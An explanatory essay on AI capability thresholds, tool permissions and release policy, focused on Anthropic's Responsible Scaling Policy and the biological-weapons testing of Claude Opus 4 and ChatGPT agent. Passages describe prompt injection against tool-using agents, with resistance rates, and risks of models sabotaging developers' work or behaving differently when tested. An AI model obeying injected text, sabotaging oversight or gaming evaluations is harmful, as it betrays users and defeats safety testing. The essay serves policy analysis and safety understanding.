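# Capability thresholds for AI tool use and restricted release: from company policy to law

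## What capability thresholds and tool permissions are

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which specified safeguards or restrictions on an AI model are required. For instance, a company might promise that once a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company will withhold it from the public until filters and checks on users are working. A tool permission allows a model to take a kind of action, such as running commands, accessing the internet or sending a payment. Thresholds mostly determine whether people can use a model and on what conditions, while permissions determine what the model may do when someone uses it.

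AI companies began publishing policies with such thresholds in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025, twelve had published one. By then, legislators had also included thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53.

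### One model, four permissions

A coding assistant is a program that works on software for its user. Suppose the user grants it one more permission at each step, while the AI model inside it stays the same.

At first the assistant is only allowed to read files. It can explain a program or point to a bug, and it can get either wrong, but a mistake does damage only if a person believes the answer and acts on it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls tools for reading and looking things up perception tools, and tools that change something outside the model action tools.

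Then the user lets the assistant run commands. Most are routine, such as running a program's tests. But a command can also erase a directory, and the assistant's mistakes now take effect before anyone has read them. Stein cites deployed agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes these incidents to tools for irreversible actions.

Internet access adds two risks. A web page can contain text that poses as an instruction to the model, and the model may obey it, which is called prompt injection. The model can also send the contents of the user's files off the machine. Reading a file of passwords was fairly harmless when the model couldn't send them anywhere. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate class of risk, in which calls that are safe individually become dangerous in sequence.

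The steps also overlap. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding assistant, Claude Code, that restricting the web-fetching tool does not cut off network access if the assistant is also allowed to run commands, because ordinary command-line programs can reach any address. A user who lets the assistant run commands has in effect given it network access too, unless the commands are confined to a sandbox (a walled-off environment with its own limits on files and connections).

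Payments come last. An error here costs money immediately, and nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) assigns every tool a risk level. Read-only tools rank low and need no authorisation. Tools that send, delete, share or pay rank medium or high, and the software hides them from the agent until the required authorisation is on record.

The model is no more capable at the end of this sequence than at the start, but the worst harm it could do to its user has grown from giving a wrong answer to emptying their account.

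### What a threshold can measure

The assistant in the example is an agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction. Being an agent is a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents partly by how complex a goal they can handle and how many kinds of work they can move between.

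Training computation is the easiest thing to measure when deciding whether a model needs restrictions. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law covers a model. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers can calculate this number without testing a model's abilities, but it is only a rough guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, concedes that better algorithms can put a dangerous model below the threshold while harmless ones sit above it. The threshold also becomes outdated. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15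 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and they doubted that 10²⁵ would continue to identify the most advanced models.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on expected harm, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. For example, a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year. A 1 in 10 million chance per year of one that kills a million amounts to the same, though whether society should treat the two alike is a separate question. Aviation regulators set such limits as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have the accident data to do this, but nobody has comparable data for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which some 30 governments back, finds that company frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk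 threshold.

Capability thresholds are a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. They are more closely related to actual harm than the number of computing operations is, and testers can measure them more easily than the probability of a disaster. METR found them in nine of the twelve published policies. In the version of Anthropic's policy in force in late 2025, one such threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies name their levels differently. Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels.

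### Ability, tendency and access

The Frontier Model Forum admits that capability thresholds can miss how people will use a system after release. The coding assistant shows why this weakness is serious, because its risk changed even though its ability stayed the same.

Behavioural tendency and access are distinct from ability. Behavioural tendency is what a model tends to do with the access it has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for safety research, describes it as how often and why a system uses a capability. Bengio and colleagues divide access into the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, and its authorisations to take particular actions, such as starting a transaction. The EU's Code of Practice makes much the same division. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,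 companies that follow the Code must consider a model's "propensities" and "affordances" as well as its capabilities.

Ability, tendency and access each require different evidence. To establish ability, testers need good elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation gives a falsely low result. To establish tendency, testers have to watch many runs and count how often the model behaves in a given way. Bengio and colleagues report a growing problem with this, since models can increasingly tell tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Access is the easiest to establish, because much of it is written down in settings. It is also the only one of the three that software can enforce. In Claude Code, a user's written instruction not to do something influences what the model tries, while a rule in the permission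 settings determines what the program will carry out, whatever the model tries.

The division has one exception. OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole synthesis of a biological threat without human help. That ability exists only in combination with tools, so a tester who examines the model alone would miss it.

### Where someone can withhold access

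A developer can limit access to a model at release. It can keep the model in-house, offer the model or some of its functions only to selected or verified users (a restricted release), offer it to everyone through its own servers, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. Publishing the weights can't be undone. Some policies specify in advance which of these choices applies at each level. Under Meta's framework in late 2025, for example, a model at the High level would not be released.

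Permissions can also apply to individual tool calls. When the model tries to run a command, the surrounding software can allow it, ask a person for approval, or block it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode reads project files without asking but asks for approval before most file edits, commands and network requests. In automatic mode, a second AI model reviews these actions instead of the person.

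The developer decides on release for everybody, while the customer or the customer's employer often decides on permissions during use. Customers can be careless, and Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts, though Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a related criticism: both company frameworks and compute rules specify what developers must do as capabilities increase, but include little about who downstream may obtain them.

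Judging by Stein's figures, much now depends on the second control. Stein catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools that connect to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, as measured by downloads. Those counts are weighted towards software developers, and a downloaded tool may go unused. But people outside the AI companies publish many of these tools, and most can do so at any time, so when a developer judges a model on release day, some of the tools it will be used with do not exist yet.

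### The steps of a decision

Most company policies consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer applies specified protections if a model reaches a specified ability. Working through one takes roughly seven steps, illustrated here with the example of a biological weapon.

1. The developer describes a threat, usually with outside experts. A novice, say, uses the model to grow and release a pathogen.
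2. It sets a threshold in advance, at the ability that would make this path realistic. Much depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Some companies instead count only the risk a model adds to what existing models already pose, and by that measure a model no worse than its rivals can pass however dangerous they all are.
3. Then comes the test. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a cheap version, which compares the new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If that fails to settle the matter, testers look for a bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, and check whether the model removes it. The most demanding version has novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model, and so measures uplift, how much better people do at a harmful task with its help.
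4. Somebody has to judge what the results mean. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger protections as a precaution. The judgement is normally the company's own. Developers often publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model, but Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.
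5. The developer adds safeguards, measures that lower the risk: training the model to refuse, filters, checks on who the user is, protection of the weights against theft.
6. It grants or refuses access. Some frameworks call for a second assessment at this point, of the risk that remains with the safeguards on.
7. After release it monitors use, closes abusive accounts, and goes back to the first step when something new turns up.

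A single tool call goes through a shorter version of this process in seconds. The rule is already set, a reviewer judges the action, and the software runs or blocks it. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the decision normally goes back to a human after three blocks in a row.

### How binding a threshold is

Two thresholds with the same wording can have very different force, depending on who wrote them and who can act when a company ignores them.

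| Degree | Who sets the threshold | What follows if a company ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | An outside body | Nothing formal | Southeast Asian governments' guide to generative AI |
| Published company commitment | The company | Criticism and lost trust | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Legal duty to follow one's own policy | The company | The state can penalise the breach | California's SB 53 |
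| Threshold set by the state | A legislature or regulator | The state can penalise the breach | The EU's 10²⁵ operations |
| Licence | An authority, often case by case | Going ahead without permission is itself the offence | Approval of new medicines |

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They also note that there is no standardised outside audit of the newer frameworks.

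SB 53 legally requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which must cover how the developer defines thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. METR found that all twelve policies provide for later revision, so a company under this kind of duty can still rewrite the text it must follow, within whatever limits the law sets.

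The EU combines a legally binding compute threshold, set by the AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice on how to assess and reduce the risks of models above that threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show compliance with the Act by other means. Under the Code, companies define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission has the power to demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled.

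A licence requires a developer to satisfy the authority before releasing a model. Under every other arrangement in the table, the developer may release the model unless a rule forbids it, and the authorities have to notice and prove any breach.

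## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic sets the capability thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Over successive revisions, it defined the thresholds in more detail but promised less about what it would do when a model reached one.

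### The promise of 2023

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. Each threshold called for a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. If Anthropic could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level, it would pause both development and deployment, as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

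Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped making safeguards a condition of launching a model would push its staff to build them quickly, and that rivals would copy the policy. It had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, showing the evidence to other companies and governments would prompt them to act too. The company already suspected that it could not build some of the later safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by states, and was counting on governments to be helping by then.

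### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 (October 2024) added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It also downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Under the first version, that ability would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, it would only prompt more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that the ability called for ASL-3 at the level first considered.

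The rules for testing changed more than the thresholds did. The 2023 policy relied on tests chosen in advance, with a full round every three months. It also set a safety buffer of sixfold in scale between the model under test and the threshold. Version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It lengthened the interval to six months, or a fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). It also dropped the sixfold figure because Anthropic did not think the science of testing could support a precise number.

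Anthropic had also broken some of its own rules in the first year. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better. The lapses do look minor, but a rule does not constrain a company much if the company can respond to missing it by loosening it.

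Version 2.1 (March 2025) split the AI research threshold in two, one level for automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 (May 2025) exempted ASL-3 security from having to withstand any sophisticated insider. Previously, the exemption covered only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards by tricking it than to have an employee steal an unguarded copy. That month it applied ASL-3 protections for the first time, because of concerns about biological weapons.

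### How other companies followed

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, as Anthropic had hoped. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of the leading developers had now promised, on paper, a version of Anthropic's pause. METR's comparison of the twelve published policies lists conditions for halting deployment and development among their common elements, along with securing model weights and fully eliciting models' capabilities in testing.

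Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels and adds early-warning tests, which are meant to give the company time to prepare its response before a model reaches a level. Anthropic's sixfold buffer had the same purpose. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

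Google also hedged its commitments before Anthropic did. From February 2025, its framework presented certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic took much the same position a year later, retreating from a firmer promise than Google had made.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

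Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said the main problem was that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous too. By the time such a study finished, more powerful models were available.

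The AI research threshold had become just as hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work.

The help Anthropic had hoped for from governments hadn't arrived either. It complained that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States. Yet the upper levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, which were still blank, would probably require measures no company can take alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-step scale of security for model weights. It describes the top step, SL5, as "currently not possible" and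 likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by filling in ASL-4 and ASL-5 with easily achieved safeguards, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

Anthropic divided the policy into what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks every leading developer should do. It will advocate the recommendations for all developers but "cannot commit to following" them alone. It also stopped listing controls for future safety levels. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that its models are safe, but can choose how to make it.

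### The thresholds in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and deploy them. | Keep ASL-3 protections or better: filters on what users ask and what the model answers, checks on trusted users who are exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways round them, and security controls. | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. |
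| **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop them. | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use. Identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. | A similar argument that holds against well-funded teams, probably with security around RAND's SL4. |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** Systems with wide access could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk. | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. |
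| **Automated research and development.** AI can replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers. | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development with AI checking them, alignment assessments, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed reports. | A strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves. |

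Anthropic defines the threshold for novel weapons by how much a model would help a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to make a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic measures this help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the bar doesn't rise as newer models become common.

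The misalignment threshold depends on access as well as ability. Anthropic calls it a "capability or usage threshold", and a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access to its internal systems. It now applies mostly to models working inside AI companies, where they might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's own commitments for this threshold include little more than disclosure, although the company says it expects to meet the recommendation.

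The two columns differ most on security. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security around SL4 for automated research. Anthropic itself commits only to completing research projects that might lead to unprecedented security, not to reaching SL4 by any date.

By August 2026, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons, according to a summary of the company's findings carried by the trading platform Webull. Anthropic had also replaced its earlier rating of "very low" misalignment risk with a more cautious one, partly because of its models' behavior during cybersecurity tests.

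### The AI research threshold in numbers

Anthropic regards the automated research threshold as met, for AI research, if either of two things happens.

One way to meet the threshold is replacement, which requires models to be able to do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If these people cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, models would meet the threshold if they could do all the same work for $5 billion or less.

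The other is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, by which Anthropic means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In its example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together give a 9-fold gain in effective scale. Two years' progress in one is therefore an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

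Doubling the output of each researcher would not be enough, since progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* states that its engineers were producing 8 times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Code is an input to AI development, so this figure does not measure how much faster the models improved.

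The new rate must also be double both what Anthropic would have expected and the fastest pace it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, in a way that makes further acceleration seem likely. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress on its existing trend. For example, suppose progress would have slowed to a 3-fold gain per year without AI tools but stays at 9-fold with them. The tools have doubled the rate, since two years of 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain, but the overall trend is no faster than before. Anthropic wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and it reasons that a steady trend may simply continue. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

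In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5.2 and did not count it as crossing the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

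If 1.9 described the overall rate of progress, a year of 9-fold progress would become one of roughly 65-fold progress, which is close to the threshold. But version 3.4 excludes a speed-up relative to a world without AI tools when the trend itself hasn't accelerated. So the estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, though it makes a confident "no" hard to defend.

Anthropic seems to have told investors something different. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its stock market debut. It adds that by 10 November Anthropic had changed the wording of its share prospectus from "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI development to "has met". This account is third-hand,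 so I would not rely on it heavily.

 

Both positions could be right if a stronger, unreleased model had met the threshold and Mythos 5.2 had not. METR's estimate of the speed-up was for such an internal model.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Since version 3.0, the policy has required Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already covered. For each danger, Anthropic must describe the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If a much more capable model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis.

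The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they also need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust.

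Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete text, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their findings. The weakness is that Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

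Anthropic invited reviewers before it had to. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the first Risk Report, criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR also doubted the survey evidence, because people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. For the August report, METR received a private version and extensive internal data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material.

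Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of non-binding goals on which it publicly grades its progress. One goal was to find more ways around its own biological weapons filters than all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, using an automated system.

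### Commitments that depend on rivals

Version 3.4 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what other companies are doing. If Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their standard, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

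Anthropic's commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The company says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases they don't cover, but it does not promise to, and a pause would hurt it most in a close race. Keeping even the promises it does make requires knowledge of rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

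### The dispute over the pause

Press coverage treated the new version as a retreat. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

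Anthropic argues in its defence that AI risk is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the careful developers stop and the others carry on, it says, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company repeated the argument in June 2026. According to the summary in The Free Press Journal's *'Humans May Soon Lose Control'*, it said a lone pause would change who was in front without producing the wider deliberation that is missing.

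Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on 1 April 2026, gives the fullest criticism. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it. But he argues that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it makes later agreements harder, among companies and between companies and governments. In Mowshowitz's summary, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks that the mistake was making such specific commitments and that aspirational goals work better. Mowshowitz replies that withdrawing a mistaken promise still does harm.

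In his companion post, Mowshowitz calls the new text a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic can change it at any time, and a standard as flexible as a "strong argument" leaves outsiders with little to rely on except trust. He also argues that if the recommendations in the policy's table describe what it would take to keep the world safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough. He cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who would see a failure to meet the recommendations, at least while Anthropic is in the lead, as a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

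Anthropic makes a good argument against pausing alone indefinitely while reckless rivals overtake it. The argument is a weaker reason for abandoning the promise in February 2026, because the company itself says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The critics' only answer to the problem of safeguards that a single company cannot build is that the company should then stop.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of its next large training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. Amodei called the training delay precautionary, and smaller-scale research continued, according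 to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that he still considered a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The delay shows that a leading company can slow down for six weeks without waiting for its rivals. But Amodei did not present it as required by a threshold, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

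## Biological weapons tests for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter ASL-3 protections, without knowing whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and work in a user's accounts. Neither company had evidence that its model had crossed the relevant threshold, but they could not confidently rule it out.

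### The cannot-rule-out rule

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and check that the model did not need even stronger protection. An unclear test result therefore led to more protection, even without proof of danger.

Anthropic had other reasons for the decision besides the rule. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had already decided to launch its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not it proved necessary, partly to get practice. The test results gave it further reason, because Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Claude Sonnet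 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4, stayed under the older ASL-2 protections.

According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI had classed as High for biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for High. OpenAI chose the classification because its recent models had been close to that threshold, and it thought that several small improvements could together push a model over it even if none looked important by itself.

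Both companies responded mainly with filters. Anthropic used AI classifiers to block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that copying the weights would take long enough for someone to notice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misuse before a High model is released to outside users. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used one monitor to pick out conversations about biology and a second, slower one to judge whether the content was dangerous. It also banned users who sought help with a weapon.

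Nobody outside the companies could enforce either decision. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had early access to test OpenAI's safeguards, and the British testers found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI patched. OpenAI's leadership still decided whether to launch, on the advice of an internal safety group.

### The tools OpenAI limited

OpenAI also restricted what ChatGPT agent could do with its tools at launch.

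| Function | Limit at launch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network access from the command line | Only simple requests to download images and certain datasets, such as official government data | Prompt injection |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Switched off | Prompt injection that extracts stored data |
| Visual browser on sensitive sites, such as email or banking | Pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation | Prompt injection, mistakes and harmful requests |
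| Purchases, emails and similar actions | The model asks the user to confirm | Prompt injection and mistakes |
| Certain websites linked to illegal or harmful activity | Blocked | Harmful requests |
| Account transfers, gambling and regulated goods | The model refuses | Harmful requests |

None of these limits came from the biology rating. OpenAI would have needed them even for a model rated far below High, because any agent that reads web pages and can send data elsewhere is exposed to prompt injection. Training alone did not stop these attacks. In OpenAI's tests with the visual browser, the model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions planted on web pages, but it resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out. A version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, had resisted 75%. These figures do not include the effect of the monitors and other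 limits around the model.

ChatGPT agent's browser was the tool that mattered most for biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI kept the browser enabled and had its biology monitors scan the agent's tool calls as well as its conversations.

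### Question tests and expert red-teaming

Question tests are the cheapest to run, but by 2025 many were no longer useful. The research group Epoch AI found that AI systems had quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, so a high score is weak evidence of how much a new model adds to the danger.

Some tests in Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models gave conflicting results. The earlier Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average of 22.1% on a virology test. But on a separate set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic had little confidence in the human grading of that second test. OpenAI's results were also mixed. Its models all scored below the median expert on one laboratory troubleshooting test, but above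 the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates on another.

Anthropic also ran two longer tests in which the model had to complete a series of tasks with tools. It would treat a score below 50% as ruling out the ASL-3 threshold, and a score above 80% as evidence that the model had reached it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so the tests did not rule out the threshold for that model either, but Anthropic released it under ASL-2 based on the other evidence. Anthropic applies the cannot-rule-out rule to its overall judgement rather than to each test, so it has considerable room to decide which results matter.

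In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length to see whether it will give dangerous help. Staff from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days testing Opus 4 this way for Anthropic. They concluded that it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many people. OpenAI had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still lack practical skills, and the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced user by months. These results are weak evidence that the model had crossed a threshold based on help to novices, although OpenAI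 had also planned its safeguards around misuse by experts.

### Trials with and without the model

In Anthropic's uplift trial, participants in groups of 8 to 10 each had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and another had Sonnet 4. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift over the internet group of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

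Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was sensible given the size of the trial. The system card gives the averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups as plus or minus 13 points, but its text does not define that range. Combining the ends of the two ranges gives an uplift of anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 times.

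The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have counted as only a 4-fold uplift, and no model could have reached the upper limit of 5. The trial could show that a model was below the threshold or leave the question open, but on this measure it could not show that a model had crossed it.

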